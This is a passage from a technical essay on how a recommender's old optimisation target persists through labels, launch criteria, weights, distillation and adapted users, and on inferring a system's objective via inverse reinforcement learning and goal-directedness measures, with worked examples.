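*Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports live trials in which extra exposure did not reinforce itself, although the simulations may suggest that it always will. YouTube Music continuously retrains its homepage ranker on the last four weeks of logs. In one trial, the team multiplied the scores of recent releases to push them up the page. Displays of new releases rose sharply at first, then returned to normal within a few days.

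The extra displays had not attracted enough clicks. According to Ranganathan and colleagues, the ranker learned from them that the promoted music was less appealing than its position suggested, and partly undid the boost. Separate rules that push down overexposed items acted even faster, and we cannot tell from the trial how much the ranker and the rules each contributed. Still, we would expect this result from a model trained on displays, because it treats a display without a click as evidence against the item. If engineers instead count unshown items as rejections, additional displays can only help an item.

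Another trial came closer to testing inherited behaviour. The team added a small component to the model, which used an item's position and the type of device to explain some of the clicks. They removed this component before using the model to rank, so that its predictions would depend less on where the predecessor had placed items. The model's prediction targets stayed the same. The trial ran for two weeks and involved millions of daily visitors.

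With the correction, the least-displayed 20% of items received 9.2% more displays than under the ordinary ranker. Engagement with music that was new to the listener rose by 4.70%, and the homepage became slightly less repetitive. Some of the old ranker's preference for familiar music therefore seems to have come from skewed logs rather than from its target. However, the correction also flattened the distribution of predicted click rates. Later stages of the pipeline were tuned for the old distribution, so those stages may have caused some of the change.

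After the team corrected the position skew, engagement with music up to a week old fell by 3.39%, apparently because new songs by famous artists had benefited from that skew. New songs also lack the history needed for a high prediction. When the team boosted items whose predicted appeal was uncertain, engagement with releases up to a day old rose by 7.75%. It rose by 5.32% even when they trained the model to estimate its uncertainty but did not use the estimate, a result they cannot fully explain.

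Other platforms know about the risk but do not always correct for it. *MELODI* (2026) describes an industrial ranker trained on purchases of displayed products, and states that the ranker can inherit exposure and position biases because it does not correct for either.

In the A and B example, removing the skew would double the number of clicks. But at YouTube Music, the position correction changed overall homepage engagement by only −0.04%, which was not statistically significant. A successor can therefore inherit a noticeable habit from its predecessor while doing almost as well on the old target, and engineers who watch only overall engagement may never notice.

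## Where an old target survives retraining and what removes it

The position correction at YouTube Music weakened one of the old ranker's behaviours but did not change its prediction targets. To remove an old target, an owner has to check the training labels, the ranking formula, the measures used to decide which models launch, the old model's weights and scores, and the users and creators who have adapted to the old system.

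### Labels, formula and launch measures

If the cooking app's new owner wants people to watch whole videos but the training data still count a click as a success, the successor inherits the old target completely. Rebalancing the logs would only help it find more clicks. To remove the target, engineers have to relabel the logs and retrain, as Pinterest did when it began to count only saves as successes. If the app never stored how long people watched, it would have to collect new data first, probably while the old recommender was still running.

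As described earlier, the ranking formula also carries over the target, which new values remove at once unless engineers tune them to raise clicks.

Launch measures are easier to miss because they may not appear in the code. Suppose the app's engineers have changed both the labels and the formula, and are testing two new versions. Version A raises full viewings by 12% but cuts clicks by 8%. Version B raises full viewings by 2% and leaves clicks unchanged. (These and all other numbers for the app are invented.) If the company refuses to launch anything that reduces clicks, only version B will reach users. The new target can then change the feed only in ways that don't reduce clicks.

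Something similar happened at Facebook two years after it introduced the "meaningful social interactions" feed described earlier. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that staff wanted to remove a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts suggested that weakening the boost would reduce false content. According to an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, the measure of meaningful social interactions that Facebook had adopted as its target in 2018, was still limiting how far later versions of the feed could depart from it.

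The clearest sign that a company still judges launches by an old measure is a record of rejected versions that did well on the new target. To remove the old measure, the company has to change its criteria for launches, and perhaps for bonuses too. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommender.

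### Weights from the old model

Continued training starts from the old model's weights, so the new model begins with all of the old model's estimates. Suppose each daily update closes 2% of the remaining gap between an old estimate and the one that fits the new logs. After $t$ days, $0.98^t$ of the original gap remains, which is 55% after 30 days and 16% after 90. But a video that the app never shows produces no new data, so its estimate may hardly change.

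Old weights mostly carry over behaviour. Rebalancing the new logs will not fully remove that behaviour, because the weights still reflect the skew in earlier logs. If the weights come from a policy trained to get clicks, they also carry over that target until training on a new reward has changed them enough.

Engineers can check for this by training a second model from random starting weights, with the same logs and target, and comparing its recommendations with those of the first. Different random starts can also produce different models, so they would need to train several copies. Starting from scratch removes the old weights, but it can be expensive. *Bridging the Gap* (Khani, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes large models for Google's video recommenders that take months of continuous training.

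### The old model's scores

A successor can use its predecessor's scores without using its weights, for example by taking them as an input. If the cooking app trains a new model to predict full viewings and gives it the old click score as an input, the model will learn to rely on that score only as far as it helps to predict full viewings. The target is new, but the successor can inherit the old model's mistakes about particular videos. Engineers can test for this by removing the input, retraining and seeing how much the recommendations change, and they can solve the problem by leaving the input out permanently.

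The other way is *distillation*, in which engineers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Platforms usually do this to get a small, fast model that performs nearly as well as a large one. Khani and colleagues describe the usual steps. Engineers train the teacher on users' recorded actions, use it to score the student's training examples, and then train the student on both the actions and the scores.

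This can bring back an old target if the teacher learned from old labels. Suppose the cooking app's student produces one number for each video and is trained on a mixture of two losses. One compares the number with whether the user watched to the end, and the other compares it with the old model's click score. If the teacher's share of the loss is $\lambda$, and both losses are cross-entropy, the best prediction is

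$$p = (1-\lambda)\,v + \lambda\, t$$

where $v$ is the rate of full viewings and $t$ is the teacher's score.

| Video | Full viewings per display | Teacher's click score | Student's prediction, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodles | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| Knife skills | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.130 |

Without the teacher, the student would rank noodles first, but it ranks knife skills first once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.23. The student still partly optimises for clicks even though the owner has changed the labels.

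A common safeguard is to give the student one output that learns from users' actions and another that learns from the teacher, and to rank with the first. *Rec-Distill* (2026) describes an industrial system built this way, partly so that a delayed or unstable teacher cannot disrupt the recommendations.

Khani and colleagues tested both designs on predictions of a user's long-term value to the platform, a noisy quantity that even large models estimate with a consistent bias. The student's typical error was 12.21 without a teacher, 12.20 with a teacher and a single output, and 12.15 with a teacher and separate outputs. They conclude that separate outputs let the student learn from the teacher while picking up less of its bias. However, separate outputs reduced the error by only 0.4% compared with a single output, and they do not report how closely the students' recommendations resembled the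 teacher's.

The teacher can still influence a student that has separate outputs. It improved an output that it did not train directly, so its influence must have passed through the layers that the two outputs share. In another test, students that learned the teacher's main engagement and satisfaction predictions raised engagement by 1.13%, but adding its remaining predictions reduced the gain to 0.85%. Khani and colleagues suggest that the tasks conflicted in the shared layers. To be sure of removing an old target, engineers should therefore drop the old teacher, or replace it with one that has learned the new target, and then retrain the student.

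### Does a student acquire its teacher's target?

The hardest case is a student model trained only on the outputs of a teacher that optimises for some target. The student may come to optimise for the same target, or it may only learn the teacher's answers to familiar requests.

Students can learn many of their teacher's answers. *DE-RRD* (2020) trains a student to preserve the teacher's order among the items a user is likely to want, and to learn from the teacher's internal representations. The student has fewer parameters than the teacher but performs about as well. Students trained with a simpler method copy the teacher less closely. *Rejuvenating Cross-Entropy Loss in Knowledge Distillation for Recommender Systems* (2025) found a clear positive correlation between the two models' rankings on three datasets, but students often placed items from the teacher's top 100 below 100th place. Neither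 result settles the question, because a student could match its teacher on such tests without responding to users as the teacher's training does.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unbiased Knowledge Distillation for Recommendation*, give more telling evidence. They compared teachers, students trained directly on users' choices, and students trained by four existing distillation methods. Their measure was the share of a user's held-out choices that the model placed in its top ten. These are the results for unpopular films in one of their three datasets:

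| Model | Share found |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.0517 |
| Student trained directly on users' choices | 0.0250 |
| Students trained by distillation | 0.0113 to 0.0242 |

The teacher found twice as many unpopular films as the directly trained student, but learning from the teacher made students worse at finding them. The same happened in all three datasets, with an average loss of 22.4% on unpopular items and a gain on popular ones. The students had inherited the teacher's bias towards popular items without its ability to find the others. Their small size cannot fully explain this, because the directly trained student was the same size.

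The researchers think the teacher's scores already favour popular items, and that distillation exaggerates this preference by treating the highest-scoring items as the best examples. To correct this, they sort items into groups of similar popularity and teach the student only the teacher's order within each group. If a score is roughly the sum of an item's appeal and a bonus for popularity, the bonus nearly cancels when two equally popular items are compared. This can remove an inherited behaviour, but the order within each group still reflects the teacher's target.

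How much a student learns also depends on the requests it sees. In *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction*, Yue, He and colleagues (2021) copied recommenders without access to their logs or weights. They submitted invented viewing histories and recorded the top 100 items returned. Histories made of random items gave poor copies, so the researchers built more realistic ones by repeatedly choosing an item from the recommender's own list and adding it to the history. This suggests that copies are most reliable on requests like those used to make them, though realistic histories also make better use of a limited number of queries.

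A copy can still act like an optimiser on new items. If the teacher scores videos with dramatic thumbnails highly because people click on them, its student may also rank a new video with a dramatic thumbnail highly. A copy and an optimiser behave differently when users' behaviour changes. Suppose the cooking app's student has learned from its teacher to show Ana knife skills, and the new thumbnail from the earlier example then raises bread's click rate from 0.10 to 0.30. If engineers retrain the student on the teacher's stored scores, it will keep showing knife skills and get 200 clicks per 1,000 visits. If they first retrain the teacher on the new clicks, the student will switch to bread and get 300.

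A student model and its loss are the same whether its teacher is frozen or still learning. But by Kenton and colleagues' criterion, which is whether a system would adapt if its choices had different effects, the student acquires only the teacher's answers if the teacher is frozen, and also acquires the teacher's target if the teacher keeps learning. Teachers that keep learning seem to be normal at Google, since Khani and colleagues keep training theirs on new data. An owner who finds an old model acting as a teacher should therefore check whether anyone is still updating it, and with which labels.

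### Users and creators who have adapted

An old target can still affect the feed after engineers have replaced every part of the system. Suppose creators have learned to use misleading thumbnails because the cooking app pursued clicks for years, and 80 of every 100 new videos a day now have one. The new recommender picks all 20 of the other videos first, but it has to fill 30 places, so a third of its feed is still misleading. Data from random displays would not help, because 80% of the randomly chosen videos would be misleading too.

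Facebook's documents contain examples of this kind of adaptation. In an internal report from April 2019, company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the 2018 change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. The party could have had reasons to blame Facebook, but the researchers reported similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India, and BuzzFeed's chief executive told the company that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

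A target can also change which creators thrive. According to Tubefilter's *The YouTube Shorts algorithm appears to have changed to prioritize newer uploads*, YouTube's later emphasis on watch time seemed to favour media companies that could afford to post long videos every day. If YouTube dropped watch time as a target, its new recommender would still have to choose from what those companies produce.

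An old target can also persist through users' histories and tastes. A user like Ana may follow dozens of channels that the previous model introduced to her, and may have come to like them. If this is why her feed looks familiar, the same model should give new users a noticeably different feed. Engineers could make the model ignore her old history, but they cannot undo a change in her tastes. Creators usually need time and a reason to move away from the old target, such as more reach or income for videos that serve the new one.

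| Where the old target survives | What is carried over | How it shows | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Target | Better data lead to more of the old outcome | Relabel and retrain, collecting new data if necessary |
| Ranking formula | Target | Changing the values reorders the feed at once | New values, tuned for the new target |
| Launch measures | Target | The company rejects versions that serve the new target but lower the old measure | New criteria for launches and bonuses |
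| Old weights | Mostly behaviour, and the target in a policy trained on the old reward | A model trained from scratch on the same logs and target recommends different items | Training from scratch |
| Old scores as an input | Behaviour | Recommendations change when engineers remove the input and retrain | Leaving out the input |
| Old model as a teacher | Behaviour, and the target if the teacher learned from old labels and still trains the successor | The student follows changes in the teacher | A new teacher, or none, and retraining |
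| Users and creators | Tastes and content that the old target encouraged | New users' feeds differ from those of long-standing users, or the available content is still made for the old target | Time, new incentives, an option to reset one's history |

### YouTube's move to watch time

Two companies have deliberately changed a feed's target without changing owners. Their experience gives some idea of how much the old logs limit such a change.

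Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) follows Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director at YouTube whose team had the recommender maximise clicks in 2011. Views rose sharply, but people often went from one video to the next without finding what they wanted. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and get a video of a man talking about the fight. On 15 March 2012, YouTube replaced clicks with watch time as the deciding factor.

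Views fell by about 20% in one day. According to Goodrow, just as many people visited the site as before, and watch time rose. YouTube's post *Why We Focus on Watch Time* similarly reports that viewing time increased "immediately" and kept rising as engineers made further adjustments.

The fall of a fifth in views is strong evidence that YouTube removed much of the old target, because a system that still maximised views should not have produced it. The people who had benefited most from the old target also noticed the change. One creator of misleading videos phoned Goodrow to complain that he would have to go back to work.

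The logs available in March 2012 came largely from a system optimised for clicks, but they evidently did not prevent a large change within a day. YouTube had spent some time collecting and analysing data beforehand and presumably already knew how long people watched each video, so its engineers did not have to wait for new logs to learn about the new target.

The totals do not show how many of the old system's other behaviours survived. The change also may not have reached every part of the site at once. Business Insider describes the March change as covering both search and recommendations, but Whiteside (2012), in *YouTubes’ search is now ranking videos by ‘minutes watched’*, reported in October that YouTube had only just given watch time priority over views in search.

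Creators soon began to adapt to the new target, not always successfully. YouTube wrote that some had shortened their videos to keep a larger share of viewers until the end, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more watch time. It warned that both tactics could fail because the system favoured videos that led to longer sessions on the site.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

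Facebook's change was slower and less complete. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that over the following months the company would predict which posts users might want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Facebook already used reactions, comments and shares, so the change reweighted existing signals as well as adding new ones. Hagey and Horwitz report that the internal point system gave one point for a like, five for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment.

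Mosseri expected publishers' pages to lose reach. From the second half of 2017 to the first half of 2018, traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix. These declines fit the new target, but other things also affect a publisher's traffic, and half-year totals are too coarse to measure how quickly the feed itself changed.

Facebook's own tests in August 2018 are better evidence. Time spent on the platform had declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while comments were falling more slowly than before and the number of daily users had mostly improved. A feed still optimized mainly for time spent would probably not have produced this pattern. But the broader aim of engagement survived. The internal documents show that Facebook made the change partly because comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and that it chose a formula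 to reverse the decline.

Neither company reported an experiment that kept the old target on one group of users and varied the logs, so we cannot tell how much further the feeds would have moved with better data. The changes show that a new target can have a large and early effect even with logs from an old system. If an owner claims to have changed a feed's target and almost nothing happens for months, skewed logs alone are therefore a less convincing excuse, at least where the old and new targets favour clearly different items.

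### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can also force a company to discard an old model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done so when companies obtained data improperly. Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica. The order covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated even partly from data illegally collected from Facebook users.

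The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, a 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum, gave the company 90 days to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" users' biometric information. Everalbum also had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The order binds the company's successors and assigns, so a sale would not end the obligation. According to JOLT Digest, FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the requirement an "important course correction" after settlements that had let Google and Facebook keep their algorithms. In 2022, a court approved a settlement with WW and Kurbo, which ran a weight-management app. The FTC said the companies had to destroy any work product that used data illegally collected from children.

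The FTC may now be less willing to use this remedy. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given photos to the facial-recognition company Clarifai. Mondaq's *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return To Section 5 Deception Complaints* describes the order as focused on truthful disclosures. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, nevertheless deleted three million photos and the models it had trained on them.

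These cases did not concern feed ranking, but an order worded like Everalbum's could be applied to a recommender trained on improperly obtained logs. The company would have to delete the old weights, so the old model could no longer produce new scores for a successor to use as inputs or learn from. A student that had already learned from the old model would probably have to be deleted too, since the company developed it at least "in part" using the data, though a court might have to decide how far that phrase extends. It is less clear whether the order would cover stored scores, because they are a model's output. The Everalbum order dealt separately with one kind of derived data, the numerical descriptions of faces.

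The order would leave the label definitions and the launch measures in place. It would probably leave a hand-set ranking formula too, although a formula that engineers had tuned on the improper data might count as an algorithm developed with that data. It would not change users' tastes or creators' habits. The company could therefore comply fully, collect new logs with users' consent, and train another model to maximise clicks.

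## Why similar recommendations do not reveal the objective

In the cooking app example, a copy of the predecessor, a system that pursues the old target and a system that pursues a new target would all have shown Cara the bread video. Such systems can make the same recommendations so often that comparing even millions of ordinary ones will not show which system is which.

### Three systems that all choose A

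Suppose a video app has three videos. Satisfaction is the average rating, from 0 to 1, given by people who watch a video. (All numbers for the app are invented.)

| Video | Click rate | Satisfaction | How often the predecessor showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.6 | Usually |
| B | 0.20 | 0.5 | Sometimes |
| C | 0.10 | 0.9 | Never |

The successor might maximise clicks, maximise satisfaction, or copy the predecessor's most frequent choice. If A and B are the only candidates, it shows A in all three cases. This choice is certain under each explanation, so by Bayes' rule, observing even a million such requests does not change the relative odds of the explanations. If 98% of the app's traffic is like this, the three systems will agree at least 98% of the time.

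Randomised choices need not reveal the objective either. Some recommenders show each item with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the item's reward and a larger $\beta$ means less randomness. With a $\beta$ of 5, a system whose objective is clicks shows A on 62% of requests and B on 38%. A system whose objective is satisfaction does the same, because satisfaction for these two videos is the click rate plus 0.3, so A beats B by 0.1 on both measures.

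Now suppose engineers add C to the candidates and show it at random often enough for a successor to learn about it. The satisfaction-maximiser switches to C, while the click-maximiser and the copy still show A. Without the random displays, the satisfaction-maximiser might keep showing A, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the target had not changed.

To tell the click-maximiser from the copy, we need a request where the predecessor usually showed A even though another video would have drawn more clicks. Suppose the figures above hold during the day, but B's click rate rises to 0.40 in the evening. The predecessor's model had no input for the time of day, so it kept showing A.

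| Request | Copy | Click-maximiser | Satisfaction-maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, with A and B | A | A | A |
| Day, with A, B and C | A | A | C |
| Evening, with A, B and C | A | B | C |

The evening request separates all three. A new video with a high click rate would be a less reliable test, because a copy that has learned from the videos' features might rank the new video first if it resembles A. In the evening case, however, the logs contain many requests where the predecessor could have shown B but showed A.

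### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of working out what a system pursues from what it does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Researchers who apply it to online services may be trying to infer a reward other than the service's own. For example, Li, Kiseleva and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems via Data-Driven Objectives*, infer what the users want. Here, the unknown is the recommender's own reward.

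#### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell characterised every reward for which a given policy is optimal. In the form given by Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a policy $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The vector $R$ lists the reward for reaching each state. $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$. $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the weight on later rewards. The condition means that taking a different action for one step, then returning to the policy, never increases the expected total reward.

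For a recommender that considers only the current request, $\gamma$ is zero. If it shows A when B is available, the condition requires only that A's expected reward be at least as high as B's. A reward based on clicks can meet this condition, and so can one based on user satisfaction. A reward of zero for everything meets it whatever the recommender shows.

#### Some changes to a reward never matter

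Two rewards can also look quite different and lead to the same behaviour everywhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if one multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds a term of this form:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, and $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state and zero to states that end the process. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change may make the resulting policy worse as measured by the original reward.

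Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and engineers set $\Phi$ to 2 when a user is absorbed in the app and 0 otherwise. The new reward adds a bonus of 1.8 each time a user becomes absorbed, subtracts 0.2 for each further step the user stays absorbed, and subtracts 2 when the user stops. If the user stops on the next step, the deduction of 2 is discounted to $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ at the time of the bonus and cancels it. The discounted deductions cancel the bonus however long the user stays absorbed, so the best recommendations do not change, even though the bonus looks like a new objective.

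This ambiguity does not matter for predicting the feed, but it can mislead people reading the code, because a new term in the reward does not always mean that the system has a new objective.

#### What remains ambiguous

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much uncertainty about the objective would remain with unlimited data of different kinds.

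If we observe an optimal policy that takes every optimal action at least sometimes, the reward functions that fit it are exactly those whose optimal actions in each state are the ones the policy takes. For a recommender, this means we learn which item is best on each request but not by how much.

A policy that randomises by the rule $e^{\beta R}$ reveals more, provided we know $\beta$. On a single request, the gap between two rewards is

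$$R(A) - R(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}$$

With probabilities of 62% and 38% and a $\beta$ of 5, the two rewards differ by 0.1. We still cannot tell what constant to add to both rewards, so clicks and satisfaction remained indistinguishable for A and B.

Skalse and colleagues prove that one can also redistribute an action's reward among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. At A's current click rate of 0.30, a reward of 1 for each click averages 0.30 per display. So does a reward of 3/7 for each display without a click, since $0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.30$. Both rewards fit today's recommendations, but if A's click rate rose to 0.50, its average reward would be 0.50 under the first and about 0.21 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that when users' responses change, a reward inferred from the old responses can imply almost any behaviour.

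This result depends on allowing a different reward for every combination of item and outcome. An investigator who considers only two possible rewards, clicks and satisfaction, each counted the same way for every video, has already excluded such rewards. The result is a more serious problem for someone who lets an algorithm find any reward that fits the logs.

The recommendations also provide little evidence about situations that the system never brings about. If the app never shows C, no user will have just watched it, so we can infer almost nothing about what the system would pursue next.

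### Telling a goal from a mistake

These results assume that the recommender pursues its reward well, or at least makes mistakes of a known kind. But if it shows A in the evening, it might be pursuing clicks badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study this problem in people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into choices and includes all biases and errors. They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

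One might hope to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward. In any programming language that meets their condition of being reasonable, three useless explanations are always among the simplest. Applied to a recommender that always shows A, they are:

- It has no goal, and follows a fixed rule to show A.
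- It is rewarded for showing A, and maximises that reward perfectly.
- It is penalised for showing A, and gets as much of the penalty as it can.

They also prove that reversing both the planner and the reward barely changes the complexity. A recommender that tries to get clicks and always succeeds is about as simple as one that tries to avoid clicks and always fails.

The further claim that a sensible account of a person's goals is more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture. It rests mainly on the complexity of human biases, so it may not hold for software. For example, a recommender that sorts items by predicted clicks has a short and sensible description. But even if that description were as simple as the others, its simplicity would be no reason to prefer it.

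Unlike psychologists, engineers can get around this problem by inspecting the planner. If the code sorts items by score and shows the top one, they can rule out a system that works against its own objective. They can then check the model's predicted click rate for B in the evening. If the model predicts 0.20, it is wrong, and the system may still be optimising for clicks. If it correctly predicts 0.40 and the system still shows A, something other than the predicted clicks on this request determines the order. Outsiders usually see only the recommendations, so they have to assume that the system is reasonably competent, and should state that assumption.

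### Watching one system in several environments

Amin and Singh separate ambiguity that no observation can remove, such as the units of the reward, from ambiguity that comes from observing too few environments. In a maze simulation with rewards from 0 to 10, the best method that used only one maze had an error of more than 5. When researchers can design the environments freely, the number of environments they need grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\varepsilon$ is the error they will accept.

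The method first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent direct choices. For each remaining state, it then asks the agent to choose between that state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each of these choices halves the range in which the state's reward can lie.

We can use the same idea to measure a mixed target. Suppose the app's successor maximises clicks plus $w$ times satisfaction, with an unknown $w$. In the daytime, A scores $0.30 + 0.6w$ and C scores $0.10 + 0.9w$, so C scores higher if $w$ is above 2/3. If the successor shows A, we know that $w$ is at most 2/3. We could then offer two videos, one 0.10 higher in clicks and the other 0.30 higher in satisfaction, to test whether $w$ is above or below 1/3. Ten pairs that each halve the range would narrow it about a thousandfold.

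Later work extends the approach. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that deliberately keep some randomness in their choices. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers, but the observed probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers because they must add up to 1 in each state. This leaves one number per state undetermined. Observing behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different weights on later rewards, determines the reward except for an overall constant. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use several tasks, aiming to generalise to new ones.

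For a recommender, a new environment can mean different candidates, different groups of users, or users who respond differently. A finished model can handle new candidates and new groups if its training data covered them. If users respond differently, engineers have to retrain the model before we can learn anything from its choices, because these proofs assume that the agent acts well in each environment. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing an agent in more environments may not let us separate its goals from its errors if we don't know how competent it is.

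### Two measures of goal-directedness

Two groups have tried to measure how well a goal explains a system's behaviour, using only the behaviour itself. Both start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

#### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system. A *device* follows a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* chooses the outputs that best serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

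$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{choices}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed choices averaged over a set of possible goals, and $M_d$ is the same average over a set of possible devices.

They tested this on an object moving around a grid, but their formulas also work for a recommender that chooses between two videos. Suppose clicks are the only candidate goal, and the system shows the more-clicked video on all of 20 similar requests. Both $M_g$ and $M_d$ are then 1/21, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.5 and we have learned nothing. More similar requests with the same result would not change this. If the 20 requests are instead five each of four different kinds, $M_g$ is still 1/21, but a device needs a separate rule for each kind, so $M_d$ falls to $(1/6)^4$, or 1/1296, and the probability rises to 0.98.

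However, a high probability would not show that the successor itself pursues clicks. If the predecessor had also chosen the more-clicked video on all four kinds of request, a pure copy of it would score 0.98 too. A test for inheritance should include the predecessor's recorded policy among the devices and use requests on which the predecessor did not maximise clicks.

The method needs a list of possible goals, a set of possible devices, prior weights for both, and a model of what each choice leads to.

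#### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular target than by guessing at random. For a single request with $n$ candidates, their measure reduces to

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \sum_a \pi(a)\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

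Here $U$ is the target and $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that shows each item with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$. Choosing the best-fitting $\beta$ allows for systems of any competence. The score is at most $\ln n$, and it is zero for a system that chooses uniformly at random.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the target does not change the score. When only A and B are available, any system therefore gets the same score for clicks as for satisfaction.

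The evening request with all three videos can separate the targets, but only after a correction. A system that always shows B scores 1.10, the maximum, for clicks. It also scores 1.10 for satisfaction, because B has the lowest satisfaction of the three and the measure treats perfect avoidance as perfect pursuit. MacDermott and colleagues mention a remedy, which is to make the score negative whenever a system does worse than random choice. These are the corrected scores:

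| System | Shows | Score for clicks | Score for satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-maximiser | B | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Satisfaction-maximiser | C | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| Copy | A | 0.04 | −0.09 |

Neither target explains the copy's choice. But on the daytime request with the same three videos, the copy shows the most-clicked video and scores 1.10 for clicks. Even the corrected measure therefore depends on someone picking the right request.

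Using the measure requires knowing which variables are the system's decisions, how those decisions affect outcomes, and either the system's policy or enough examples of its choices. It also requires specifying a target. If the target is unknown, one can search a class of possible targets. MacDermott and colleagues suggest this for a recommender suspected of influencing users' preferences in an unknown way. But the more targets the class contains, the more likely it is that one will fit by chance.

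### The rule for choosing discriminating cases

The investigator should first list the explanations to test, including at least the predecessor's recorded policy, the old target and the new target, and write down what each predicts for every available request. The investigator should then choose the request whose least informative answer would rule out the most explanations, observe the answer, and repeat with the explanations that remain.

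For the video app, the daytime request with A and B never rules out any of the three explanations. Adding C would leave two if the successor shows A. The evening request with all three videos leaves only one, whichever video the successor shows, so the investigator should start there. This is a simplified version of the procedure that Amin and Singh use to choose environments. They prove that their procedure needs more tests than the best possible plan by only a logarithmic factor.

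The successor's training data should contain enough displays of every video in the test to show which is best. Otherwise, even a request that appears to distinguish between objectives can mislead the investigator. With 400 evening displays each of A and B, for example, the standard error of the difference between their click rates is about 0.03, well below the true difference of 0.10. With 20 displays each, it would be about 0.15, and a click-maximiser could easily choose the wrong video. The investigator should also check that every video in the test can pass candidate selection and the filters.

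Investigators should use several kinds of request, because any single kind may have a peculiarity that nobody noticed. If the successor keeps making choices that none of the listed explanations predicts, the list is incomplete. If two targets would lead to the same recommendations for every request the platform receives, investigators should report that the system could be pursuing either, and test again once new videos or changes in users' behaviour mean that the two targets would lead to different recommendations.

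## Retraining experiments that vary data and target separately

Well-chosen requests can show how a successor behaves, but not always which part of its training caused the behaviour. Engineers with full access to a platform can identify the cause by training several successors that differ only in their data or their target.

### Four successors

Suppose a video app recommends ten videos at a time. The predecessor pursued clicks, and the new owner wants full viewings. (All numbers for the app are invented.) The engineers train one successor for each combination of data and target:

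| | Old target (clicks) | New target (full viewings) |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's logs | logs/old | logs/new |
| Randomised traffic | random/old | random/new |

The procedure has five steps:

1. For a few weeks, fill a small share of requests with randomly chosen videos and handle the rest as usual. Record clicks and full viewings for both.
2. Draw the same number of displays from each source. For the two targets, use the same displays and change only the label.
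3. Train all four successors with the same architecture and settings, starting from the same random weights.
4. Change the target wherever it appears, including the ranking formula, and hold the rest of the pipeline fixed.
5. Compare each successor's recommendations with the predecessor's on discriminating cases, where copying, the old target and the new target would produce different lists.

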